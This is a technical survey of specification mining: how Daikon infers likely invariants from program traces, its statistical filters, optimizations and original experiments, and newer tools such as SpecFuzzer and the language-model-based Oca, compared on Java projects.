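# Inferring specifications and invariants from the observed behavior of programs and neural networks

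## Specifications, traces and what can be inferred from them

Specification mining automatically infers statements about a program's behavior from evidence the program leaves behind, usually recordings of its runs. The result may be a fact about values (an index never drops below −1), a rule about the order of events (a program opens a file before reading it), or a small diagram of the states an object passes through. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) introduced the name, though related work on recorded runs is a few years older.

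A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program or component should do. Tools that prove programs correct need one to prove the program against, and people who change old code would like one too. The field exists because hardly anyone writes specifications by hand. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) calls formal specifications "tedious and difficult to write", and *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (Liu, Müller and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as rare. But nearly every program has runs that can be observed, including those its test suite causes. An *inferred specification* is a statement generalized from such runs. It describes what the system did, which may differ from what its developers wanted.

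Specifications are especially scarce for neural networks. Networks learn from examples, often without a high-level requirement, as Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) point out in *Prophecy*. Several groups have therefore tried to infer specifications from the values a network computes internally as it runs.

Some writers reserve "specification" for a description of intended behavior, written in advance. Nimmer and Ernst (2002), in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, use it for any precise mathematical abstraction of what a program does, arguing that nobody can know what someone had in mind when writing a formula. Their argument is logically fair, but this usage blurs the distinction between intended and actual behavior. Because that distinction matters most when a tool's output is wrong, it helps to call the output an "inferred specification".

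### A stack without documentation

Nimmer and Ernst, and later Ernst and colleagues, tried their methods on StackAr, a Java class of about 50 lines from a textbook on data structures. It implements a stack, a pile from which the last item in is the first item out. An array, `theArray`, holds the items, and a whole number, `topOfStack`, gives the position of the top item, or −1 when the stack is empty. Imagine the class with its comments stripped and a test suite as the only other file in the folder. One test might create a stack with room for three items and then make six more calls:

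| Call | `topOfStack` before | `topOfStack` after | `theArray` after | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `StackAr(3)` | – | −1 | null, null, null | – |
| 2. `push(a)` | −1 | 0 | a, null, null | – |
| 3. `push(b)` | 0 | 1 | a, b, null | – |
| 4. `topAndPop()` | 1 | 0 | a, null, null | b |
| 5. `topAndPop()` | 0 | −1 | null, null, null | a |
| 6. `push(c)` | −1 | 0 | c, null, null | – |
| 7. `makeEmpty()` | 0 | −1 | c, null, null | – |

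This is a *trace*, the record of one run. A recorder writes down the values of variables at places in the code called *program points*, usually the entry and exit of each procedure. For each call, Liu and colleagues record the arguments, the state before and after, and the outcome, which is either a normal return or an exception. Such a trace can contain more than the tests check. In their bank account example, the test asserts only that a deposit raises the balance, but the trace also shows an internal checksum rising by 31 times the amount, and a language model included both facts in the inferred specification. Other traces omit the values and keep only a sequence of events. For the stack, that would be the seven method names in order.

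Every row satisfies −1 ≤ `topOfStack` ≤ `theArray.length` − 1. An *invariant* is a property that is true every time execution reaches a given program point. Seven rows cannot establish an invariant, but they support a *likely invariant*, a property that was true in every observed run and that a tool offers as a guess about all runs. Daikon, the invariant detector that Ernst and colleagues built, reports exactly these bounds at the entry and exit of StackAr's public methods.

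Some properties apply to a single procedure. A *precondition* must hold when the procedure starts, and a *postcondition* then holds when it ends. For the StackAr constructor, Daikon found the precondition that the requested capacity is not negative. Its postconditions are that the array's length equals that capacity and that `topOfStack` is −1.

The trace also fits the ordering rule that no `topAndPop` comes before the first `push`. No single row can confirm or refute this rule, because it concerns a sequence. In their review of 110 papers, *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications*, Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli (2025) therefore class such rules separately from invariants, which a program can check at one instant.

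Finally there is the *state machine*, a finite set of states with transitions labelled by events. Replace each exact value of `topOfStack` with the answer to one question, whether the stack is empty, and the seven calls collapse into six transitions:

```
start      -- StackAr    --> empty
empty      -- push       --> non-empty
non-empty  -- push       --> non-empty
non-empty  -- topAndPop  --> non-empty
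non-empty  -- topAndPop  --> empty
non-empty  -- makeEmpty  --> empty
```

Two transitions labelled `topAndPop` leave the non-empty state because the machine no longer records the number of items, which determines which transition applies. *Mining Object Behavior with ADABU* (Dallmeier, Lindig and colleagues, 2006) describes a machine of nearly the same shape, mined for Java's `Vector` class from a run of an email client. The tool queries an object before and after every call that might change it, and classifies the numbers returned as negative, zero or positive. With exact sizes, the machine would have needed at least as many states as the largest vector had elements.

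### From runs to an inferred specification

The methods behind these results all record runs, propose candidates, discard those the runs contradict, filter or rank the rest, and check what remains.

Recording a trace requires extra code that writes down values while the program runs. Ammons and colleagues, for instance, replaced library functions with wrappers that make the real call and then print its name, arguments and result. A *candidate* is a property proposed for testing against the traces. Daikon makes candidates by filling in the variables in *templates*, which are fixed forms such as x ≤ y. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) describes Oca, a newer detector that gets candidates from a language model.

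An inference tool can start by treating every candidate as true, then delete each one at the first record that contradicts it. In the stack trace, call 1 contradicts "`topOfStack` ≥ 0", and call 7 contradicts "Every slot above `topOfStack` is null", because c is still in the array after `makeEmpty`. "`topOfStack` ≥ −1" remains. "`topOfStack` ≤ 1" also remains, but only because the test never put more than two items on the stack at once. Nimmer and Ernst observe that false candidates tend to be contradicted early, so the amount of computation depends mostly on how many candidates remain.

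Daikon filters out properties that may be coincidental or unhelpful. It estimates the probability that a property would appear by chance in random data, and reports the property only if that probability is below a limit the user sets. It also tries to omit properties implied by others it reports, such as `topOfStack < theArray.length`, which follows from the upper bound above. It can also skip comparisons between unrelated quantities, such as a temperature and a clock reading, even if one is always smaller than the other.

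State-machine miners may depart from the pipeline at this point. Ammons and colleagues learn a machine whose transitions are weighted by how often the runs use them, then remove the rare transitions. A single odd run has little effect on such a machine, whereas it is enough to rule out an invariant. Which treatment is better depends on whether the odd run was a bug or a legitimate rare case, which can't be determined from the trace.

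The last step, checking, needs evidence beyond the original runs, which can come from a proof tool, fresh inputs, or a person who reads the list. *Precision* is the share of reported properties that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct properties that the tool reports. In a worked example from Nimmer and Ernst, a tool reports six invariants, a proof checker can verify four of them, and the full verified set needs one more that the tool missed. Precision is 4/6, or 0.67, and recall is 4/5, or 0.80. A *false positive* is a reported property that held on the observed runs but does not hold in general.

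In that example, "correct" means that one particular checker could prove that the code has the property. Someone who compared the same six invariants with what the programmer intended might well get different numbers, so published error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how correctness was judged.

### The coverage gap and the intent gap

An inferred specification can be wrong because the observed runs are only some of the possible runs, a problem we call the coverage gap. It can also be wrong because it describes what the program does, including its bugs, rather than what its developers intended. This is an intent gap, Lahiri's (2026) term in *Intent Formalization* for the difference between what a user means and what a program does.

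Daikon's output for StackAr illustrates the coverage gap. It includes the invariant that no item in the stack is ever null. Ernst and colleagues explain that the class has no such requirement, but the tests never push null. `topAndPop` returns null when the stack is empty, so a caller who trusted the invariant could take null as the sign of an empty stack and stop early on a stack with a null in the middle. The statistical filter doesn't prevent this error, because the pattern comes from how the tests were written, and a thousand more pushes of non-null items would only make it look less like chance.

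The ordering rule inferred from the seven calls fails in the same way. The code of `topAndPop` deliberately handles an empty stack by returning null, but the trace doesn't include a call on an empty stack. Dallmeier and colleagues treat a call that they never observed in a given state as incorrect. This is sensible for a vector's `remove`, but here it would forbid a harmless call.

Liu and colleagues describe this using sets of behaviors, where a behavior is a pair of states, one before a method runs and one after. B_code contains the behaviors of the implementation, B_test those that the tests exercise, and B_spec those that the candidate specification allows. B_test is a subset of B_code by construction. The non-null invariant is false because B_code contains a behavior, pushing a null, that B_spec excludes. Adding more tests enlarges B_test and narrows the gap between it and B_code.

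In general, no finite number of tests can close this gap. Ammons and colleagues cite E Mark Gold's theorem on learning languages from examples as the formal reason. Any finite sequence of examples from an infinite language could also have come from some finite language, and the learner has no basis for preferring either. For example, the seven calls above fit both a machine that allows pushing and popping forever and one that allows only these seven calls, in this order.

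A false inference of this sort can still be useful, because it shows what the tests left out. Nimmer and Ernst had a test suite that covered all the code in Java's `Vector` class, and Daikon reported that the elements were never null on entry to `toString`. This held only because the tests never called `toString` on a vector containing null. The false invariant led them to a real bug, since `toString` in that version of Java threw an exception on any such vector.

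The last row of the stack trace shows the intent gap. Nimmer and Ernst expected Daikon to find that unused slots of the array are null. The pop methods keep these slots null, which roughly doubles the length of the methods, because a leftover reference prevents Java from reclaiming the memory of an item that is no longer needed. Daikon did not report the invariant because `makeEmpty` leaves the old items in the array. Nimmer and Ernst judged this a likely error and corrected it in their copy of the class.

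Suppose nobody had expected any particular behavior from `makeEmpty`. If the method only resets `topOfStack`, a miner could infer the postcondition that it leaves the contents of the array unchanged. This holds for every run, recorded or not, and a proof tool could confirm it, but it is wrong as a statement of what `makeEmpty` should do. More testing would only add support for the postcondition. Nimmer and Ernst acknowledge that no checker can assess how well a specification reflects what the programmer intended.

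Traces don't label call 7 as a mistake, so inferring intent from them requires an assumption. Ammons and colleagues assume that common behavior is often correct. Their example is a server program that opens a network connection, uses it and closes it, except on one path where it returns without closing. If most runs avoid that path, a miner can infer that connections should be closed and flag the exception as a bug. The assumption is reasonable there but useless for `makeEmpty`, which leaves old items behind every time it empties a stack that contains any. Liu and colleagues, who have long-lived industrial systems in mind, instead take the implementation itself as the reference. That is defensible for code that has worked for years, but it eliminates the intent gap by definition, because whatever the code does counts as intended.

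Reading the code does not reveal the programmer's intent either, at least by default. *Seeking Specifications* (2025) describes a language model that wrote specifications for C programs, including a buggy palindrome checker. The model's reasoning identified the bug, but its specification described the code as written. Its output came closer to the intended behavior when the prompt told it to prefer that behavior. The intent had to come from somewhere other than the code's behavior, and Lahiri argues that ultimately only the user can supply it. For example, a program written to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might return 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. A specification miner could describe either program perfectly without establishing which one the user had asked for.

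### What a trace of a neural network would be

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of *layers*. Each layer consists of *neurons*, units that each compute one number, called an *activation*, from the numbers they receive. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, write α_n(x) for the activation of neuron n on input x. They call the list of activations for a chosen set of neurons N the activation trace of x, written α_N(x), and note that it is available after any execution of the network. A trace of a network over many inputs is a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, and a layer corresponds to a program point. Gopinath and colleagues record such tables one layer at a time. One layer they record, in a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits, has 32 neurons, so each image's row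 contains 32 numbers, or 32 on/off marks if they record only whether each activation is above zero. They also store a label for the output with each row, such as the digit the network chose.

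## How Daikon finds invariants in recorded values

Daikon tries a fixed list of property forms on every combination of recorded variables and reports the properties that no run contradicted. Michael Ernst and three co-authors first published the idea in 1999. Ernst gives the fullest account in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants* (2000), where he recalls that many researchers expected the approach to fail because the traces might be too large to process, or the false invariants too numerous for anyone to pick out the true ones. Much of Daikon's design deals with these two problems.

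### What Daikon records

Daikon starts with an *instrumenter*, a tool that adds code that records values to the program. Each programming language needs its own instrumenter. The first ones handled C, Java and Lisp. The project's home page, *The Daikon invariant detector* (UW Program Languages and Software Engineering Group), now lists eight languages as well as spreadsheet files.

A running C program keeps no record of how long an array is, so recording code that reads past the end of one can crash the program. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (2001), avoided this by tracking the smallest and largest positions the program had used in each array. Their instrumented programs could run more than ten times slower because they spent most of their time writing out data.

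The Daikon (2025) user manual describes an artificial program point called `OBJECT`, in addition to procedure entries and exits. It combines the values seen at the entry and exit of every public method of a class, except at entries to constructors, when the object's fields have no values yet. A property that holds there, such as the bounds on `topOfStack` in the stack example, is true of an object whenever outside code can use it. Daikon does not normally record a procedure's local variables, so its output describes the procedure as a caller sees it. A programmer can find properties in the middle of a procedure by inserting a call to a dummy procedure, passing it the variables of interest, and reading the dummy's preconditions.

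Many useful properties concern quantities that no variable holds. Daikon therefore computes *derived variables*, expressions that it treats like any other variable. From an array it derives the length and the first and last elements, and for an array of numbers also the sum, minimum and maximum. From an array `a` and a number `i` it derives `a[i]`, `a[i-1]` and the part of the array up to each of those positions. At an exit it adds the value each variable had on entry, written `orig(x)`, so that a postcondition can describe a change. For example, Daikon can express `topOfStack = orig(topOfStack) + 1` for the stack's `push` method.

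Derived variables soon outnumber the recorded ones. In `replace`, a C program used heavily in the 2001 experiments, the average program point had 6 recorded variables and 65 derived ones. Daikon limits the number by deriving variables in stages. For example, if `j` has never been less than the length of array `A`, Daikon does not create `A[j]`. It also stops after two rounds of deriving variables from other derived variables.

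### The template library

Templates apply to one, two or three variables. These are the main ones in the 2001 version, where a, b and c are constants that Daikon works out from the data:

| Variables | Templates |
|---|---|
| One number | x = a; x is one of a few values; a ≤ x ≤ b; x ≠ 0; x leaves remainder a when divided by b |
| Two numbers | x < y, x ≤ y, x = y, x ≠ y; y = ax + b; y is a standard function of x, such as its absolute value; any one-number property of x + y or x − y |
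| Three numbers | z = ax + by + c; z is a standard function of x and y, such as their maximum or product |
| One array | the elements are in order; the elements are all equal; any one-number property of every element |
| Two arrays | one is part of the other; one is the reverse of the other; an order or linear relation between them |
| An array and a number | the number is in the array |

The researchers chose forms of invariant that seemed natural from their experience of programming and writing specifications. They later added some and dropped others, but only between experiments, to avoid tuning the tool to a particular program. In 2007, Ernst and colleagues counted 75 forms of invariant and 25 kinds of derived variable.

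### Eliminating candidates by hand

Ernst illustrates elimination with a small C procedure, `inc(x, y)`, which adds `y` to `*x`, the number stored at memory address `x`, and returns the result. Each row below is a *sample*, the set of values from one visit to a program point, here the procedure's exit. Calls 1 to 7 are Ernst's, with A and B standing for the two addresses, and calls 8 and 9 are hypothetical.

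| Call | `x` | `orig(*x)` | `y` | `*x` | `return` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 13 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | B | 14 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | A | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | A | 7 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| 9 | B | 15 | −4 | 11 | 11 |

Here is what happens to nine of the many candidates:

| Candidate | First call that contradicts it |
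|---|---|
| `orig(*x) = 2` | 2 |
| `*x` is odd | 2 |
| `x = A` | 3 |
| `y = 1` | 8 |
| `y < orig(*x)` | 8 |
| `*x = orig(*x) + 1` | 8 |
| `*x > orig(*x)` | 9 |
| `*x = orig(*x) + y` | none |
| `return = *x` | none |

After Ernst's seven calls, six of the nine candidate invariants remain, and four of those six hold only because of the inputs the tests happened to use. The most misleading is `*x = orig(*x) + 1`, which looks like a complete description of the procedure but leaves out `y`. Call 8 eliminates three of these four because it is the first to use a different value of `y`.

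Daikon adjusts some candidates to fit new values instead of discarding them. The observed range of `orig(*x)` starts as 2 to 2, then widens to 2 to 3 at call 2, 2 to 13 at call 3, 2 to 14 at call 5 and 2 to 15 at call 9. The linear template with three variables has three unknown constants, so it needs three independent samples before it can predict anything. While `y` is always 1, the data fit `*x = orig(*x) + y` and `*x = orig(*x) + 2y − 1` equally well. Call 8 determines the constants, and call 9 is the first to test them.

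### The test against coincidence

A candidate invariant can hold in every sample by chance if few samples could have contradicted it. Each template has its own formula for the probability of such a coincidence.

Take x ≠ 0. Suppose the recorded values of x fall in a range of r whole numbers that includes zero, but none of the s samples is zero. If every number in the range is equally likely, a single sample misses zero with probability 1 − 1/r, and all s samples miss it with probability

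(1 − 1/r)^s.

Daikon reports x ≠ 0 only if this probability is below a limit. With r = 100 and a limit of 0.01, that takes 459 samples. The test for x ≠ y works the same way. If x and y each range from 1 to 9, they will differ in all three of three random pairs about 70% of the time, since (8/9)³ ≈ 0.70. Three such pairs are therefore little evidence that x ≠ y always holds, but forty would be enough to pass the test at the same limit.

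The limit of 0.01 comes from Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, who chose it partly so that their readers could see some spurious invariants. They recommend a much smaller value for real use, and Ernst calls 0.01 "too lenient". At 0.01, a tool that checks millions of candidates would report thousands that hold only by chance. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 raises the number of samples needed in the first example from 459 to 917.

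Upper and lower bounds need a different test, because every finite set of numbers has a largest and a smallest member. Daikon reports a bound if the values near it are about as common as the rest, as if an even spread stopped there. It also reports a bound if the extreme value itself is unusually common, as if something had clipped larger or smaller values to it. If the values just become rarer toward the extreme, Daikon doesn't report a bound there.

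Daikon uses the test only to decide which invariants are worth printing, not to measure the probability that an invariant is true. The test assumes that values are evenly spread, which program values seldom are, and Ernst defends this assumption only as "as good a default as any".

Repeated samples can also mislead Daikon. In one experiment, Daikon recorded values in a program that sums an array, at the start and on each pass through the loop. From 100 random arrays, it got 100 samples at the start and 1,107 at the loop, or about eleven per array. The array never changes while the program runs, yet Daikon reported at the loop, but not at the start, that the array's first element is never zero. The observed first elements ranged from −99 to 96, which is 196 possible values. By the formula above, the chance of never seeing a zero is about 0.60 with 100 samples but only 0.003 with 1,107, because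 the formula counts each repeat as a new sample.

Daikon's remedy is to let a sample add confidence only if the program has assigned a value to the variable since the last visit to that program point. Ernst compared this rule with counting every sample, on several C programs with 1,000 test cases each. Counting every sample added 33 irrelevant invariants and lost 6 relevant ones, out of roughly 5,000. This difference was small, but with 300 test cases the choice of rule affected more than a tenth of the output.

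### Cutting redundant and irrelevant output

Ernst's figures for `tcas`, a 136-line C program for avoiding aircraft collisions, show how much each filter removes. Daikon created about 5.5 million candidates, and the recorded values contradicted all but 23,687 of them. The coincidence test removed 10,694 of those. Daikon removed another 9,985 because they followed from other invariants, which still left 3,008 to report, or about 22 for every line of code. It also avoided creating another 1.7 million candidates, nearly all because they followed from invariants it had already found.

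Most redundant invariants have simple causes. If x and y are always equal, every property of x is also a property of y, so Daikon picks one of them and ignores the other. If x is always 5, reporting that x is odd or at least 5 adds nothing. One invariant can also imply another, as x > y implies x ≥ y. Daikon has a separate check for each such pattern, because a general theorem prover would be too slow.

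A property can also be true and independent of the others but still useless. In `replace`, Daikon reported `lin < pat`, which compares the memory addresses of two pieces of text. *Abstract types* prevent such comparisons by grouping variables according to how the program uses them. Two variables share an abstract type if the program adds, compares or assigns one to the other, directly or through a chain of other variables.

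Ernst computed these groups with Lackwit, an existing tool that analyzes source code. In three C programs, the average variable had 8.8 others that Daikon could compare it with. Requiring the same declared type reduced this to 4.5, and Lackwit reduced it to 0.6. With Lackwit, Daikon reported 55% as many invariants overall and 27% as many relations between two variables. The method can miss true invariants. For example, a program that sums an array of positive integers never compares the array index with the running total, so Daikon would no longer report that the index is at most the total. Ernst could construct such cases easily but found none in real code.

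### Processing one sample at a time

The first version of Daikon looked for constants and equal variables, then for properties of single variables, then for relations among two or three variables. This order let it skip redundant work, but it kept the recorded values in memory. On `replace`, which has only 563 lines, it ran out of memory at some program points with more than 3,500 test runs.

In 2004, Perkins and Ernst published an incremental algorithm, which updates the set of invariants as each sample arrives. *Performance Enhancements for a Dynamic Invariant Detector* (Xiao, 2007) explains how it works. The main difficulty is that a redundant candidate invariant may stop being redundant. For example, Daikon might ignore y for 10,000 samples because it has always equalled x. If the two differ in the next sample, Daikon must determine which properties of y held in all the earlier samples.

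Daikon keeps equal variables in a set and checks candidate invariants for only one of them, the leader. When another variable in the set takes a different value from the leader, Daikon splits the set, copies the leader's invariants to that variable and tests the copies against the new sample. Copying is safe because the two variables had identical values until then, so any invariant that held for one also held for the other.

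A variable that has been constant so far needs even less, because its single value is enough to reconstruct its history. In the `inc` example, Daikon can store `y = 1` for the first seven calls without creating candidates such as `y > 0` or "`y` is odd". When `y` becomes 20 at call 8, Daikon can work out which of these candidates hold for both 1 and 20.

Daikon does not need separate samples for the `OBJECT` program point, because a property holds there exactly when it holds at every method entry and exit that feeds it. Daikon combines the results from those points at the end.

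Other implications are harder to handle. In an example of Xiao's, the first two samples of (x, y) are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and Daikon stores only x = y, which implies x ≥ y. The next sample, (2, 1), rules out x = y, so Daikon must start checking x ≥ y separately. It could keep a link from each invariant to everything it implies, but the links would take up as much memory as the omitted candidates. Daikon instead searches for the affected candidates, which Xiao found took 20% to 40% of the running time when there were many variables. The developers accepted the delay because running out of memory would end the run without an answer. According to Ernst and colleagues, these four optimizations together reduce the number of invariants to check by 99%.

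The optimizations also make Daikon harder to test, because a candidate missing from memory may be false, or it may be true but implied by something else. Xiao wrote a version without optimizations, ran both versions on the same data and compared the results after restoring the implied invariants. The comparison exposed bugs in the optimizations and in the code for the invariants.

The number of variables at each program point matters most for the cost. With templates of up to three variables, v variables give on the order of v³ candidates. Program points are independent of one another, so doubling their number only doubles the work. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues summarize the time as

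O((v³ · f + t · s) · p),

where f is the short time it takes to reject a false candidate, t the number of true invariants at a program point, s the size of the test suite and p the number of program points. They measured `replace` and describe the growth with v as roughly quadratic, but their data suggest something milder. On their trend line, five times as many variables take about eight times as long, whereas quadratic growth would make it twenty-five times. Users with very large programs still tend to analyze only a part at a time.

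DIDUCE, a tool for Java that Hangal and Lam presented in 2002, avoids most of this overhead by checking one very simple property while the program runs. For each binary digit of a value, it records whether that digit has been 0, 1 or both. After the values 4 and 6 (100 and 110 in binary), the last digit has only been 0, so the value 5 (101) breaks the pattern. DIDUCE then prints a message, updates its record to allow both digits in that place and continues. It applies this check to a variable's current value, its previous value and the difference between them. It cannot express a relation such as x ≤ y, but a pattern that breaks shortly before a crash is a useful clue. According to Ernst and colleagues, the tool helped explain several known errors and revealed two new ones.

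### Conditional invariants

Many properties hold only under some condition. For example, the absolute value of x equals x if x is positive and −x if x is negative. Daikon finds such properties by splitting the samples at a program point into two groups, looking for invariants in each, and comparing the results.

Ernst gives an example with four samples of (x, y): (1, 2), (0, 0), (3, 8) and (4, 0). No simple relation fits all four. If Daikon splits them by whether x is even, it finds that y = 0 for even x and y = 2^x for odd x, and it can report both as a single if-then-else rule. In a more practical case, the stack class, Daikon splits the calls to `isFull` by whether the method returned true or false, and finds that it returns true exactly when `topOfStack` is the last position in the array.

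Choosing the condition is the hard part. Ernst's version took conditions from the program text, such as the tests in `if` statements, and also used methods that take no arguments and return true or false. It used one condition at a time because two conditions and their combinations already define at least 13 sets of samples. Splitting also leaves fewer samples in each group, so an invariant that passes the coincidence test on the whole trace may fail it on both groups.

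Ernst also considered random splitting, which doesn't require choosing a condition in advance. If 90% of samples satisfy some property, then 11 random groups of ten samples give a 99% chance that every sample in at least one group satisfies it. Daikon can detect the property in that group and then use it as the condition for a proper split. If only half the samples satisfy the property, reaching the same confidence requires 4,714 groups, so the method works best for properties that are nearly always true.

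### The original experiments

To test Daikon, the researchers first needed programs whose correct invariants were already known. They found them in *The Science of Programming*, a 1981 textbook in which David Gries derives short programs from formal specifications. They translated the programs of two chapters into Lisp, wrote simple tests and ran Daikon on the results. It reported every precondition, postcondition and loop invariant that the book states formally. (A loop invariant is true at the start of each pass through a loop.)

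Gries's specification for the array-summing program requires that the length n is not negative and that the result s is the sum of the elements. Daikon found that s is the sum and that n equals the actual size of the array. The book omits the condition on the array's size, although the sum of the whole array depends on it. Because the random test arrays had 7 to 13 elements, Daikon also reported that n lies between 7 and 13. The researchers then generated arrays from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. The accidental bounds disappeared, and the output almost exactly matched the book's specification.

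This evidence is encouraging but limited. The programs had fewer than 20 lines each, and the researchers wrote the tests themselves with the book's intentions in mind. Daikon could find the central postcondition only because its list of derived variables already included the sum of an array.

The second experiment used `replace`, a program that finds text matching a pattern and replaces it. The program had 21 procedures and no comments or documentation. Its pattern language already had a `*` operator, meaning "zero or more of the preceding item", and two programmers had to add `+`, meaning "one or more". Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues gave them Daikon's output from 100 test runs and left them to work independently.

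The programmers planned to copy the procedure that handles `*` and modify it. They believed that its loop always ran at least once, which required the variable `lastj` to be less than `*j`. Daikon reported only `lastj ≤ *j`, so the programmers searched the trace for calls in which the two were equal. In some of these calls, `*j` was 101 or more, although the array it indexed had 100 elements. The program had been writing past the end of the array, and apparently no one had noticed despite a suite of 5,542 tests.

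Other invariants saved the programmers effort. In the main pattern-reading procedure, one parameter was always zero and another was always the null character, so the programmers only had to understand that case. Two procedures had been called equally often, which showed that the 100 runs never took a certain branch. After the change, the programmers inferred invariants again and confirmed that most of the program behaved as before.

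The study had no comparison group, and the researchers concede that the programmers could have learned everything they did through careful reading and ordinary debugging. Finding the array error is still impressive because nobody was looking for it. The programmers noticed it when Daikon did not report an invariant they believed was true, so Daikon was most useful here to people who already had expectations about the code.

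A third study in the same 2001 paper covered 424 student solutions to an exercise about sharing pizza. The researchers took eight relevant invariants from the programs with perfect grades and counted how many of them Daikon found in each solution. Daikon tended to find more of them in better programs, but it never found all eight in one program. Some students calculated an important quantity inside a print statement without storing it in a variable, so Daikon had no value to examine.

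### What the templates leave out

Daikon cannot report a property that fits none of its templates, even with derived variables, no matter how many tests are run. The 2001 library had no template for linear relations among four variables or for the balancing rules of a red-black tree, a common structure for keeping data sorted. It could express the sum of an array but not the sum of the squares of its elements.

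Some of the gaps affect quite ordinary code. Ernst ran Daikon on a textbook queue that stores its items in an array and wraps around to the beginning when it reaches the end. The essential rule for adding an item is that `back`, the position of the last item, moves forward by one and wraps around if necessary:

`back = (orig(back) + 1) mod capacity`

Daikon reported only that `back` changes. For a method that removes an item from a linked list, it reported that the list never gets longer. The full rule is that the list gets shorter by one if the item was present and otherwise stays the same. Daikon missed this rule because none of the conditions it could split on tested whether the item was in the list.

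Templates also cannot express what a value is for. In the `replace` experiment, several invariants together showed that `*j` starts at zero and regularly increases by one. The programmers had to infer for themselves that it marks the next free place in the compiled pattern.

Users can add templates with a little code, and Ernst says he deliberately left many out to limit computation and complexity. Daikon tries each new template on every suitable combination of variables. A template for the queue's wrap-around rule would involve three numbers, so Daikon would have to try it on every triple of numbers at every program point, even in programs without a queue.

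## Invariants proposed by language models and checked on test runs

In several recent systems, a language model reads the source code and suggests candidate properties, so the detector doesn't need a template for every useful one. The systems still use test runs to decide which candidates to keep. The main example here is Oca, which Arvan and colleagues described in October 2026.

### Evolutionary and random search

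Two earlier Java tools, GAssert (2020) and EvoSpex (2021), went beyond templates by using evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most successful candidates. Each tool searches a narrow language. GAssert's covers mainly arithmetic and logic, and EvoSpex's covers paths through linked objects. Widening either language means redesigning the steps that alter and recombine candidates.

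*Fuzzing Class Specifications* (Molina, d'Amorim and Aguirre, 2022) instead generates candidate invariants from a grammar. Its tool, SpecFuzzer, builds a grammar of possible expressions from the fields of a class and expands it at random into as many as 2,000 candidates, which Daikon checks on test runs. The grammar includes "for all" and "there exists", so SpecFuzzer could find that every element of an ordered linked list is at most as large as the next. With its own templates, Daikon established this only for the first few elements.

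Random expansion also produces many useless candidates. For the list's `insert` method, 437 candidates held in every test. SpecFuzzer shortens such lists by running the tests on *mutants*, copies of the class with small deliberate faults. It drops any candidate that holds on every mutant, groups those that fail on the same mutants, and keeps one from each group. This left 16 candidates for `insert`, three of them false.

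The filter can also remove good candidates. For StackAr, the stack class from the earlier sections, 2,067 candidates passed the tests and covered seven of the eight postconditions the researchers wrote by hand. After filtering, SpecFuzzer reported 70 candidates, which covered only five.

### How Oca finds candidates

A language model can use names, comments and the code itself to guess which expressions are worth testing. Arvan and colleagues illustrate this with `convert`, a method in the Java framework Spring that turns a collection into a single object of a requested type. In outline, it works like this:

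```
if source is null:                      return null
if sourceType already fits targetType:  return source
if source is empty:                     return null
otherwise:                              convert the first element and return it
```

Oca reports this property at the method's exit:

`!sourceType.isAssignableTo(targetType) || result == source`

In words, if the collection's type already fits the requested type, the method returns the collection itself. Daikon reported only that the method leaves one field, `conversionService`, unchanged. Daikon's templates can't call `isAssignableTo`, because that method belongs to Spring.

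Oca prompts the model for up to five invariants at each method entry and exit. The prompt contains the method's code, the variables in scope, an outline of the class with its documentation, and one or two worked examples. The researchers chose this prompt by testing six prompting strategies, then six choices of context, on six large Java projects and counting the candidate invariants that survived the tests. Worked examples gave 19,273 survivors, compared with 17,643 for a plain prompt, and adding the class outline raised the count to 20,518. Replacing the outline with recorded arguments and return values gave only 18,804, and the model sometimes based invariants on incidental details of those values, such as their range. The researchers acknowledge that the count is a crude measure because it gives trivial and insightful invariants equal weight.

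Oca throws out obvious tautologies and candidates that don't compile. It inserts the rest into the program as checks and runs the test suite. A candidate becomes a likely invariant if the tests evaluate it at least once and it is never false and never throws an exception. Oca has no coincidence test and no abstract types, because its short list of sensible candidates contains few meaningless comparisons.

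### Candidates that run arbitrary code

Daikon's templates compare recorded values, but an Oca candidate can call the program's own methods while the program is running. If that call removes an item from a queue, the rest of the run no longer shows how the program behaves on its own. Existing tools for proving that a method changes nothing are so conservative that they would reject many harmless candidates, so Oca instead looks for tests that start to fail once the checks are added.

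When a test fails, Oca uses *delta debugging*, which reruns the test with smaller and smaller sets of candidates until it isolates the cause. If one of eight candidates is responsible, halving the set three times finds it. If several cause the failure together, the search stops at a set where removing any one candidate makes the failure disappear. Oca then disables that set and reruns the tests to confirm. It still misses side effects that no test detects.

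Even a call without side effects can distort the results. Suppose the model proposes that `this.conversionService.convert(source, sourceType, targetType)` is never null when `convert` exits. Checking this repeats the conversion, which may call another converter that has its own checks. Those checks would run on inputs that exist only because of the first check, so Oca might delete a candidate that holds in every real run. Two checks could also trigger each other forever. Oca therefore evaluates only one candidate at a time on each thread (a sequence of steps that a program can run alongside others) and skips any other checks it reaches during that evaluation.

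A candidate may also call a method that never returns. Oca kills a run that produces no output for too long or exceeds its time budget. It then disables the candidate it was evaluating and starts again with twice the budget, up to a cap. If a run stalls at the cap while no check is active, Oca disables the most recently evaluated candidate, which may not be the cause.

### Oca and Daikon compared

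Arvan and colleagues ran both tools on the same six projects and on five from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with their fixes.

| | Oca | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| False positives in a manual sample | 9 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Bugs exposed | 9 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Invariants that call a project-specific method (average of 11 projects) | 28% | 0% |
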